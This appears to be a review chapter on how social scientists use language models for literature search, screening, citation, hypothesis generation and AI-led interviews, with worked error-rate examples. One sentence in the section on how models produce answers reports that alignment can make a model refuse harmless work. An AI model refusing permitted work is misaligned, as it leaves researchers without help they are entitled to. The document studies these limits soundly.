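# Generative AI in Social Science Research: Uses, Limits and Rules at Each Stage

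## Language models and the stages of social research

Social scientists study how people vote, work, migrate, raise children and judge one another. Much of their evidence consists of words, in interviews, questionnaires, newspapers, laws and field notes. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to an instruction. OpenAI made such a program available to anyone with a web browser when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and researchers quickly began using it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, counted 10 papers that used generative AI at the 2023 annual meeting of the American Political Science Association, and more than 100 a year later.

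Social scientists use AI as a tool, but Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, writes that they can also study it, and that it gives them reason to renew their theories of technology and society. For example, a sociologist who investigates how a platform's algorithm ranks posts about migrants is studying AI, while one who has a language model sort those posts into friendly and hostile ones is using it as a tool.

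### The research cycle

Most empirical projects pass through roughly the same stages, though rarely in strict order. For example, a team might want to know whether attitudes to immigration harden when a reception centre for asylum seekers opens nearby.

| Stage | What the team does | Where a language model can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Reads earlier work on contact between residents and newcomers | Finding and summarising papers |
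| Question | Settles on a claim that evidence could contradict | Suggesting hypotheses, or objections to them |
| Data collection | Surveys towns with and without a centre, before and after; one member spends a year in one of the towns | Drafting questions, interviewing, transcribing, simulating respondents |
| Annotation and interpretation | Sorts written answers into categories; reads interviews and field notes for meaning | Labelling answers, proposing themes |
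| Analysis | Compares the change in attitudes between the two groups of towns | Writing and running code |
| Writing | Drafts and revises the paper | Editing, translating, drafting |
| Evaluation | Answers reviewers; other researchers rerun the analysis | Commenting on the manuscript, checking the code |

Annotation means assigning texts to categories or scores so that researchers can count them. Social scientists have traditionally called this "coding", which is confusing now that they also write computer code.

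### How a model produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, such as a question, a set of instructions or a whole interview transcript. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token available to it comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping rule. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt as the starting point for a probable continuation.

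The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions of the next token in real text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies, a phase called alignment. The basic procedure does not check whether sentences are true, so a model can produce a plausible reference to an article that does not exist.

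A model's training data also ends at a date called the training cut-off. A model with a January cut-off has no information about a reception centre that opened the following June, unless the researcher supplies it or connects the model to a search engine. Older studies pose the reverse problem, which researchers call leakage. If the team asks a model to predict the result of an experiment from 2015, the published result may have been in its training data, in which case the prediction is partly recall.

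A language model can give different answers to the same question partly because of chance. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Residents who oppose the centre worry most about", and gives "housing" a probability of 50%, "crime" 30% and "schools" 20%. The program usually draws at random according to these probabilities, so three researchers may get three different answers. A setting called temperature (T) makes the probabilities more or less even by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three values become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling, which leaves "housing" with about two chances in three, "crime" with about one in four and "schools" with about one in ten. When T is close to zero, the program picks "housing" nearly every time, so the answer is repeatable but may still be wrong.

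Argyle and colleagues stress that small changes to a prompt, such as reordering the text or swapping phrases that seem to mean the same thing, can also alter the output substantially, and that a prompt that works well on one model often does badly on another. Alignment tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers and can make it refuse harmless work. Researchers have seen models fail at a task because the prompt contained an irrelevant racial stereotype, which is a hazard for a team that wants to sort hostile remarks about migrants. Argyle and colleagues therefore ask authors to report the exact model, the date, the means of access, all settings and the full text of the prompt. Even that record may not be enough if the company withdraws the model, which is one argument for using open-weight models that researchers can download and keep in a fixed version.

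Unlike a chatbot, which returns its text and stops, an AI agent runs a language model in a software loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. Given a survey file and a question, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can write an analysis, run it, correct its own errors and report a result, although how far to trust that result is a separate question. In *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research*, Davidson suggests treating a project as a set of roles, each with its own tasks, and asking whether AI completes each task without human intervention (automation) or helps a person who stays involved (augmentation). In spring 2026, Davidson thought that most research tasks would go better with an astute researcher involved. That judgement depends on the models available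 at the time, and Davidson wants researchers to revisit it task by task as models improve.

### What a tool lets a researcher find out

A list of tasks doesn't show that a model's usefulness varies from person to person, which matters a good deal in social research. A useful term for this is epistemic affordance. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), Gibson points out that a flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between adults and children, so the affordance depends on both the surface and the sitter.

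Philosophers of science later applied the idea to instruments. Harré (2014), in *New Tools for Philosophy of Chemistry*, treats what an experiment shows as a property of apparatus, experimenter and world combined. Humphry Davy's battery, electrodes and molten sodium hydroxide made it possible for someone who knew how to use them to isolate sodium. Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira (2025), in *Ecological Perspectivism*, extend this to scientific knowledge in general, which they say describes the possibilities that reality offers relative to our instruments and abilities. Educational technologists use the phrase more narrowly. TEL Thesaurus' *Epistemic affordance* applies it to how a computer environment helps or deliberately constrains a learner. In research, a tool's epistemic affordance is what it makes possible or easy for a given researcher to find out and, by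 extension, what it hides.

The immigration team's survey researcher has 20,000 written answers to the question "What, if anything, concerns you about the new centre?" Before language models, assistants would have needed months to read them all, and many teams left such answers unread. A model can sort them in an afternoon, and the researcher can check its labels against a random sample that people have annotated. However, unusual answers that fit none of the categories may be lost.

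The ethnographer has spent a year in one town and has 400 pages of notes. A model can search them, translate dialect passages and propose themes, but it has only the notes. The ethnographer remembers that the café went quiet when a certain councillor came in, and may not have written it down. A smooth thematic summary doesn't show that such details are missing, and it can make the notes look more complete than they are. The model gives the ethnographer's colleague access to evidence that was previously out of reach, while it helps the ethnographer get through familiar material faster, at some risk of oversimplifying it.

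In *From Research Tool to Epistemic Actor*, Boriati (2026) argues that generative AI co-produces social knowledge, since it proposes categories, puts them in persuasive prose and circulates them as if they were settled. Models can influence research this way. Once a model has proposed "worry about housing" as a theme, for example, the team will probably start to see it everywhere. It is more doubtful that this makes the model an "actor". Boriati denies that it acts intentionally and keeps the researcher responsible for validation, and Harré's older view that instruments shape findings without being agents seems to explain the same facts.

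### Valid measures and false findings

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept the researcher has in mind. A survey item on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants measures a preference about numbers and is a poor guide to how someone treats an immigrant family next door. The same problem arises when a model sorts answers into "hostile" and "not hostile", because it may label a complaint about rents as hostile even though the team's definition would exclude it.

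A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist, as when the team reports that centres harden attitudes and they do not. A false negative is a real effect that the study misses, often because the sample is too small. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive in a single test. If the team runs twenty independent tests where no effect exists, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the figure is usually lower, but it still rises with every attempt. Researchers can choose which towns to compare, which years to include and how to handle missing answers. Defensible choices like these that can change a result are known as researcher degrees of freedom, and software that runs twenty analyses in a few minutes makes it easy to try many of them.

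Measurement errors can also produce a false finding. Suppose 20% of residents are hostile in both groups of towns and the model identifies all of them. Suppose it also wrongly labels as hostile 10% of the remaining answers in towns with a centre, where people mention asylum seekers more often, and 2% elsewhere. Measured hostility will then be 28% in towns with a centre and about 22% in the others, a gap that comes entirely from the labelling. Errors that are equally common in all towns shrink real differences instead. If the model mislabels 10% of hostile answers and 10% of the others in every town, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8.

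### Who uses these models, and for what

A 2023 survey by the journal *Nature*, re-examined in *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (2024), put researchers in the social sciences, humanities and arts among the least frequent users of generative AI. The newest figures by discipline come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent. Regular use of agents was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, 6% in both public health and communication, and 4% in education. Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names.

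Anthropic sells Claude Code, one of the agents it asked about, and recruited respondents by offering access to paid Claude accounts, so the 81% should be treated with caution. The ranking of disciplines is less affected, because sampling bias would have to be far stronger in economics than in education to create a nearly tenfold gap. The ranking also fits the concept of an affordance, since an agent that writes and runs statistical code is most useful to people whose evidence is already in data files.

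Writing code was the most common use of AI, reported by 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users, followed by editing. Only a third of all AI users had ever drafted prose with AI. Agent users reported about 75% more working papers over six months than comparable colleagues, but no more journal submissions. Anthropic's researchers warn that early adopters may already have been more productive.

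Sociologists surveyed a year earlier were less enthusiastic. Between January and June 2025, Alvero and colleagues surveyed 433 authors from 50 sociology journals, using a random sample plus extra computational researchers. Their sampling was the most careful of these surveys, though only 11% of the general sample and 24% of the computational one replied. About 34% had used generative AI to help with their writing, the most common purpose. Only 4.5% agreed that its output can be trusted. One respondent treated it "as an inexperienced, mediocre RA" (research assistant). Contrary to the team's expectations, computational sociologists mostly did not differ from the rest.

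Published work shows much lower figures. According to *When AI Meets Science* (2026), 2.8% of works in the social sciences and humanities in 2024 used AI, compared with 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering. This count includes any kind of AI used in the research but excludes works that only discuss AI, whereas the surveys include anyone who has ever used a chatbot to edit a paragraph.

Social scientists' answers about AI can depend on the word "AI" itself. For *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues (2025) emailed 8,000 researchers at American universities. Half, chosen at random, received questions about "AI". The other half received the same questions about "machine learning", the broader family of methods, including language models, that learn from data to classify or predict. Of the 284 who completed the survey, 52% of the machine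 learning group reported high or very high acceptance in their field, against 36% of the AI group. Respondents had less experience with machine learning, though, as 40% had never used it and only 27% had never used AI. The random split makes the difference in acceptance credible, but with a response rate of 3.6%, it is hard to say whom the respondents represent.

In the 15 interviews that followed, most participants took "AI" to mean language models. They worried about bias, opaque systems, students who never learn to think through a problem, and the lack of agreed standards. One doctoral student in psychology had a rule for extracting information from articles, which was to annotate 50 by hand and let the system do the other 1,000 once it reached 99% accuracy. Checking the system this way is sound, but 50 articles is a small sample. Even a model that makes no mistakes on 50 randomly chosen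 articles could, at the usual 95% confidence, have an error rate of nearly 6%, which would mean almost 60 faulty articles in the next thousand.

Few researchers have learned such checks in a course. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM) received 322 responses to its *2026 AI Survey* (2026) in April and May 2026. In the past year, 84% of respondents had used an AI assistant for research or policy analysis, and a third had used one daily or almost daily. Accuracy was a barrier to wider use for 80%. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports, from the same survey, that 80% had taught themselves and 16% had received training from their university or employer.

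The remaining subject is governance, meaning the rules, incentives and checks through which journals, universities, funders, associations, companies and states shape how research is done. An ethics board governs research when it forbids the ethnographer to upload field notes. A company also does so, less visibly, when it retires the model that the survey researcher's labels depend on. In the APPAM survey, 38% of respondents said their institution had no formal rules on AI, and 91% wanted clearer standards for when and how to disclose its use.

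## Searching the literature and choosing a research question

Before the immigration team surveys any town, it needs to know what others have found about reception centres and local attitudes. The most thorough method is a systematic review, in which researchers follow a procedure fixed in advance. They search databases, screen the results for relevance, extract the findings of the remaining studies and combine them. Language models can help at every step, but if the search or screening misses a relevant study, the mistake may never be noticed because nobody reads that study in the later steps.

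Four organisations that publish evidence reviews have agreed on common rules for using AI: Cochrane (health care), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health practice) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour, and holds them responsible for the result. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies, but generally need not declare help with spelling.

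RAISE is a set of three guidance papers on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish verification, where people check a tool's output, from validation, where they test how well the tool performs on their own review. They call for verification when a model helps to formulate the question, translates a search or drafts text, and validation when it screens studies, extracts data or assesses study quality. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, reports that the current recommendation for all language models is to "proceed with mitigations".

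### Searching

Database searches combine words with AND and OR, so they miss studies that use a different word. A model is good at suggesting alternatives. For the immigration team, it might add "refugee accommodation", "asylum centre" and "dispersal policy", plus the Danish and German terms. Griffith University's *Responsible use of generative AI in systematic reviews* (2026) treats brainstorming search terms as much less risky than screening or interpretation. A useless term adds irrelevant records, which the team later discards. Translating a search from one database's syntax to another is riskier, because a misplaced bracket can drop hundreds of records without the team noticing.

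The team can check the search by testing whether it finds, say, twenty relevant studies taken from earlier reviews. If it misses any, their titles and keywords will usually show which search terms to add. The list of studies should not come from the model that helped write the search, because both may then have the same gaps.

Asking a chatbot for "the main studies on asylum centres and attitudes" can be a good way into a topic, but it returns a short list that may change from day to day and doesn't show which studies are missing. A model could also replace the search string by reading every new record in a database. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (2025), Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues proposed this method for finding randomised trials.

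### What screening error rates mean

Next, reviewers read titles and abstracts and discard clearly irrelevant records. Two measures describe how well a person or a model does this. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records discarded.

Suppose the team's search returns 5,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a model screens them with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It keeps 95 relevant records and misses 5. It also keeps 980 of the 4,900 irrelevant ones, which leaves the team 1,075 records to read. That is almost 80% less reading, although fewer than one in ten of the remaining records is relevant. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a program that discarded every record would score 98%, while the model scores 80%.

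A team can check for missed records by reading a random sample of those the model discarded. Here, 5 of the 3,925 discarded records are relevant, and a sample of 300 will contain none of them about two times in three. If the sample contains none, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1% of the discarded records, or nearly 40, are relevant. If 40 were relevant, the model's sensitivity would be about 71% rather than 95%, and the team could not tell the difference. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 5, people would have to read about 1,770 discarded records, which defeats the purpose of using a model.

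It is much more efficient to test the model on records the team already knows to be relevant. If the team collects 60 of them and the model keeps 57, its estimated sensitivity is 95%, with a confidence interval from about 86% to 99%. The team should write the prompt with one set of records and test it with another, because a prompt adjusted until it works on 60 records may do worse on the next 60. Even then, the estimate is probably a little high, because known studies tend to be prominent and the model may have seen them in training, which may make them easier for it to identify.

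### How well models screen

People miss relevant studies too. At the Danish Center for Social Science Research, student assistants found on average 78% of the relevant records and researchers 88% (Vembye, *How to Use Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) Models as Reliable Second Screeners*, 2026). Researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health found 84%. In *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners*, Vembye, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models on three psychological reviews and concluded that they detected relevant studies about as well as typical human screeners. Each model found more than 80% of the relevant studies. In complicated reviews, one short prompt for each inclusion criterion worked better than a single long prompt.

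Vembye also co-wrote AIscreenR, the software that runs these screenings, so a test from another group is useful. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models on 1,131 records for a psychology review of how people interpret one another's gaze. The criteria were hard to apply because many studies track eye movements without asking what a look means. One researcher screened everything, four trained assistants divided the records among themselves, and GPT and Gemini models made seven complete runs. Of the 316 studies that turned out to be eligible, the researcher found between 82% and 83%, as did the assistants together and GPT-5.4 when it received the records in files of about 100. The researcher needed almost 20 hours, while the GPT run took 12 to 24 minutes of a person's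 attention.

Combining readers worked better. The researcher and the assistants together found 98% of the eligible studies, and the researcher and GPT-5.4 together found 97%. Running GPT-5.4 a second time with the same instructions helped much less. The two runs classified 94 records differently, but together they found only 87% of the eligible studies, compared with about 97% if their errors had been unrelated. A second run of the same model misses mostly the same studies, so the second reader should be a person.

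Even these figures are optimistic, because a study could not count as missed if the researcher, the assistants and the two model runs chosen in advance all discarded it before the full-text stage. They all discarded 209 records. A later GPT run kept 13 of these, and when the researchers looked again, they could not rule out two. Most published tests of screening have a similar problem.

More tests have been done in medicine, and their results vary widely. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* reports the sensitivity and specificity of four models from 2024 on five clinical questions. The last two columns of the table apply the models' error rates to the immigration team's 5,000 records.

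| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant records missed | Records left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 97% | 15 | 232 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 93% | 12 | 431 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 6 | 829 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 6 | 1,074 |

When AI models screen papers for a literature review, those that leave less to read usually miss more relevant papers, and newer models don't necessarily miss fewer. In one comparison cited in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), GPT-3.5 identified 90% of the relevant papers and excluded 71% of the irrelevant ones. The more advanced GPT-4 excluded almost all the irrelevant papers but identified only 81% of the relevant ones, missing about twice as many as GPT-3.5. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*,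 which included a review of economic evaluations, two models kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while a third kept as few as 77%.

When a model screens papers, the prompt matters as much as the choice of model. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports results for 515 prompts on open-weight models. Sensitivity averaged 84% and specificity only 37%, and both varied widely. The prompts with the best balanced score would have saved more than eight weeks of work but found only 72% of the relevant studies, so a team that chooses its prompt by balanced score may choose the wrong one. The number of records given to the model at once can matter too. GPT-5.4 found only 67% of the eligible studies when Figalová's team gave it all 1,131 records at once. However, *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language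 Model Performance* reports that models from 2025 handled large batches without a substantial loss of performance.

There is no agreed standard for how well a screener must perform. Vembye recommends a minimum sensitivity of 75%. Cochrane's CESAR project, which is testing AI tools in about 15 review updates, will drop a tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. The average Danish student assistant would not meet CESAR's standard. The two thresholds serve different purposes, since Vembye's model works alongside a person who reads every record, while CESAR is testing whether a tool can match established methods. As a second reader, a model is already a clear gain for teams that can afford only one human screener. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single screener wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. Letting a model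 discard records that no person has seen is much harder to justify, particularly in social science, where abstracts often do not state clearly what a study is about.

### Extracting and combining findings

Extraction means copying details of each study, such as the country, sample size, effect and standard error, into a table. This step has been tested less. *When AI Meets Science* used a language model to identify AI methods in abstracts, and five people checked its output for 911 of them. The model found 99% of the methods the human coders agreed on, and 90.5% of the methods it listed were correct. Its typical errors were counting reviews that discussed AI without using it and misreading terms like "artificial limb".

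Taking an effect size from a full article is harder. Suppose a study of 800 residents, half of them near a centre, finds a difference of 0.3 points on a hostility scale with a standard deviation of 1, so the standardised effect is 0.3. The standard error of each group's mean is 0.05, and tables often print the standard error where a reader expects the standard deviation, or the reverse. A model that mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation will report an effect of 6. Someone will probably notice an effect that large, but in a smaller study the same mistake gives a less implausible number and could go unnoticed.

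Reviewers extract data from far fewer studies than they screen, so a person can compare every number that enters the calculation with the article. This is quick if the model has to quote the passage and name the table it used. CESAR will drop an extraction tool if it finds less than 92% of the data or if more than 3% of its entries contain major errors. Developers can still overfit a prompt to the test studies, and DESTinY, a project that builds tools for evidence synthesis, lists how to avoid this among its open questions. According to Vembye, many countries' licences with publishers forbid researchers to upload full articles to commercial AI services, which is a reason to run a model locally.

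The last step is synthesis, and Thomas and Hair's main warning is that "Summarisation is not synthesis". For example, three studies might estimate how much contact with newcomers changes hostility. The first finds −0.30 (standard error 0.15), the second −0.25 (0.12), and the third, which is very large, 0.00 (0.03). A summary would probably report that two of the three studies found a reduction. A meta-analysis weights each study by one divided by its squared standard error, so the third counts for about 91% of the total. The combined effect is −0.025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model can write the code for this calculation and draft the text around it, but the team should run the calculation in standard software and trace every sentence of the draft back to a row in the extraction table.

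### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes invent references, partly because the form of a reference is easy to predict. A model asked for studies of asylum centres and local attitudes can produce the name of a well-known immigration scholar, a title in the usual style and a journal that publishes such work, even if no such paper exists. A search tool reduces the problem by giving the model real records to copy from, but the model can still generate missing details itself.

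Several teams have counted how many of these references reach the literature. The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) and PubMed Central. The first three host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, while PubMed Central holds published journal articles. Some references always fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team measured the failure rate before language models spread and treated the later excess as fabricated.

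By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. At the SSRN rate, a paper with 50 references would contain about one invented reference on average. The projected total for 2025 across the four collections was 146,932 fabricated references. Most affected papers contained only a few, which suggests that authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. Peer review caught few of them. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained.

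The method cannot identify individual fake references, and a change in the kind of sources people cite could also raise the excess. Still, a sharp rise in all four collections is hard to explain otherwise. Other counts are much lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the study by Zhao's team with one in *The Lancet*, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in a single month. The gap probably comes from the methods, since fakes that must be confirmed one by one are harder to count than a statistical excess. Both studies found rising numbers, as did *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which applied deliberately strict criteria to computing education research. Verified fakes at that field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

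Authors can avoid invented references by importing references from a database into their reference manager instead of pasting them from a chatbot. If a reference's origin is unknown, its digital object identifier (DOI) should lead to an article with the same title and authors. A Google Scholar entry is weaker evidence that a paper exists, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that exist only because other papers cite them. Someone also has to open the article to check that it supports the claim, since no tool does this reliably yet. arXiv now bans authors for a year over evidence of carelessness such as invented references.

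### What models choose to cite

Real references suggested by a model can also distort a literature review. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 language-processing conference papers and removed about 64,000 sentences that contained citations. They had six models write replacement sentences citing the same number of real papers, based on the section heading, the neighbouring sentences and basic details of the original paper. Another model judged whether each sentence supported the cited work, contrasted with it or only mentioned it.

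Contrasting citations made up 19% of those written by human authors and 11% to 17% of those written by the models. The models replaced 13% to 31% of the contrasting human sentences with supportive ones and rarely did the reverse. For supporting citations, they chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people had chosen. For contrasting citations, they chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's choices. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left its more supportive tone essentially unchanged.

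The experiment measures what a model does by default. The model had no information about what the authors thought of the cited work, and a researcher who tells it that a study contradicts their own should get a more critical sentence. The papers come from a single field, and criticism may work differently in sociology or economics. There is some evidence from real papers, though. Zhao and colleagues looked at papers containing fabricated references and found that the genuine references in them leaned towards more productive and more highly cited authors than those in comparable papers.

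The same habits have an advantage. In Liu's data, people cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models chose such work in less than 2%. A model may therefore help the immigration team find work outside its own circle. But it is a poor guide to who disagrees with whom, so the team should search for critics separately, for instance by reading recent papers that cite a famous study.

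### Generating research questions

Researchers now ask models to propose studies that would fill gaps found in literature reviews. In the best-known comparison of model and expert ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing either wrote proposals or judged them without knowing which came from a model. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The model also repeated itself when asked for many ideas.

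The novelty result looked weaker a year later. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look specifically for unacknowledged sources in 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts found that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it. A judge who does not recognise the source of an idea will call it novel, so the earlier ratings were probably too generous. *From Text to Discovery*, a 2026 review of language models in research by Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, still describes the originality and practicality of the models' suggestions as variable.

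Economists and psychologists have tried more structured methods. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's police photograph whether a judge would order detention before trial. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. The economists then generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in predicted detention and asked people to describe the difference. People noticed that some faces were better groomed and some were fuller. Neither feature was known to influence judges, so these descriptions gave the economists two new hypotheses, which they could test with new ratings of the original photographs.

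In *Automating psychological hypothesis generation with AI*, Tong and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract causal claims from 43,312 psychology articles. They joined these claims into a network and used it to predict missing links, which produced 130 hypotheses about well-being. Judges rated the hypotheses about as novel as doctoral students' ideas and more novel than those of a language model working alone, but these ratings do not show whether the hypotheses are true. Models can also forecast the results of experiments, which might help a team choose among its ideas, although leakage can make the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

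The main worry is that generative AI makes the whole pool of ideas less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but the assisted stories resembled one another more. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found the same loss of variety in brainstorming. When people had to invent a toy out of a brick and a fan, nine who used ChatGPT independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

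The same mechanism should apply to choosing a research question, although the task differs from inventing toys and researchers have more prior knowledge to pull them in different directions. If twenty teams ask the same model why reception centres might harden attitudes, it will probably suggest competition for housing, fear of crime and the tone of local news to most of them. Each of these hypotheses is reasonable, and each team is better off than it would be with no idea, but the field ends up with many studies of the same three explanations. Hao and colleagues (2026) report a similar narrowing of topics across the sciences.

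A team can limit this by writing down its own ideas before consulting a model, then using the model mainly to look for objections to each idea and earlier work on it. The search should use several wordings, since an old idea often has another name in another discipline. The ethnographer's observation that the café went quiet when a certain councillor came in could become a hypothesis about how local politicians change what residents dare to say in public. A model is unlikely to propose this hypothesis if it hasn't been given the observation.

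## Interviewing and surveying people when both sides can use AI

Once the immigration team has settled on a question, it needs to hear from residents. A questionnaire can reach 1,500 of them, but closed questions only record views the team thought of in advance. Interviews let people explain themselves, but each one takes an interviewer's time. Language models can now conduct thousands of interviews within hours, by text or voice. But some respondents use the same models to write their answers, so a team that works online may end up with one model interviewing another.

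### How an AI-led interview works

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents free software for such interviews. The researcher writes a prompt with the topic, an outline and rules of conduct. The outline sets the opening question, so every interview starts the same way, and a limit on the number of questions, often about 30. The immigration team might open with "What has it been like to live here over the past year?", which doesn't mention the centre. After each reply, the software sends the model the prompt and the whole conversation so far, and the model returns the next question.

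The rules come from a sociological handbook on interviewing. The model should ask open questions, never suggest an answer, ask for concrete events, and find out why people hold their views. It should also ask one thing at a time, though the models of 2025 did not always do so. Near the end, it asks whether the respondent wants to add anything and how well, on a scale from 1 to 4, the conversation captured their views.

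The model ends an interview by returning a code that the researcher has defined in the prompt. It does this when it has covered the outline, when the respondent wants to finish, or when the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic. The software recognises the code, shows a closing message and saves the transcript. For interviews about what makes life meaningful, Geiecke and Jaravel added a code for possible signs of depression, which displayed links to mental health services.

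Other teams give the model less freedom. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, wrote all the main questions themselves and let the model only rephrase them, skip any the respondent had already answered, and ask follow-ups. They ran a small open-weight model on their own server, which keeps confidential answers away from an outside company. On the first day, the model repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages. The team discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

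Larger models need testing too. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026, *AI Conversational Interviewing*) tried their prompts on the newly released GPT-5 just before their fieldwork on migration attitudes in Germany. It asked too many follow-up questions and let the interviews go on too long, so they stayed with the older GPT-4o. They had also asked assistants to play difficult respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview. The immigration team should run the same kind of test on the exact model it plans to use, then keep the model and prompt unchanged until fieldwork ends.

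### Depth, effort and candour

AI interviews elicit more from people than open text fields do. Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans to discuss meaning in life with a model or to write about it in text fields. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average and the other group wrote 190. Two sociology doctoral students compared 20 pairs of responses and found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgements.

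The comparison with human interviewers is less certain. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with either the model or a trained but non-expert interviewer. The median interview took about 28 minutes in both groups, but the model asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers asked 14, mainly because a person needed 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. The model collected 65% more text, in somewhat shorter answers. Coders rated answers to the human interviewers as slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). This difference could be due to chance, but with such a small sample, a human advantage of 0.7 points is also possible.

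Typing puts human interviewers at a disadvantage, so Geiecke and Jaravel also compared four kinds of interview. Eight sociology doctoral students graded transcripts without knowing which kind they were reading. They gave two grades, with 5 as the best, one relative to what a top expert could have achieved in a text chat and the other relative to what a top expert could have achieved face to face.

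| Interview | Grade against an expert in a text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Person, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the order of the first two rows could easily change in another sample. The AI voice interviews scored higher than those by people who had to type, and there is no sign here that they were much worse than face-to-face interviews by doctoral-level interviewers. The graders read only transcripts, so anything a face-to-face interviewer noticed but did not put into words could not improve the grade.

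Wuttke and colleagues show what the immigration team might gain. Supporters of the German parties SPD and FDP gave similar answers on an 11-point immigration scale, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5. In the interviews, though, social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. The scale alone would not have revealed such contrasts, which Wuttke and colleagues present as exploratory.

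The interviews demand effort from respondents. Of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, only 571 remained in the analysis. About a quarter were lost because respondents had to type in an identification number by hand and the records could not be matched, which is easy to fix. Many others did not finish, especially those who had to use voice. People who spoke produced about 600 words on average, twice as many as those who typed, and typed answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange.

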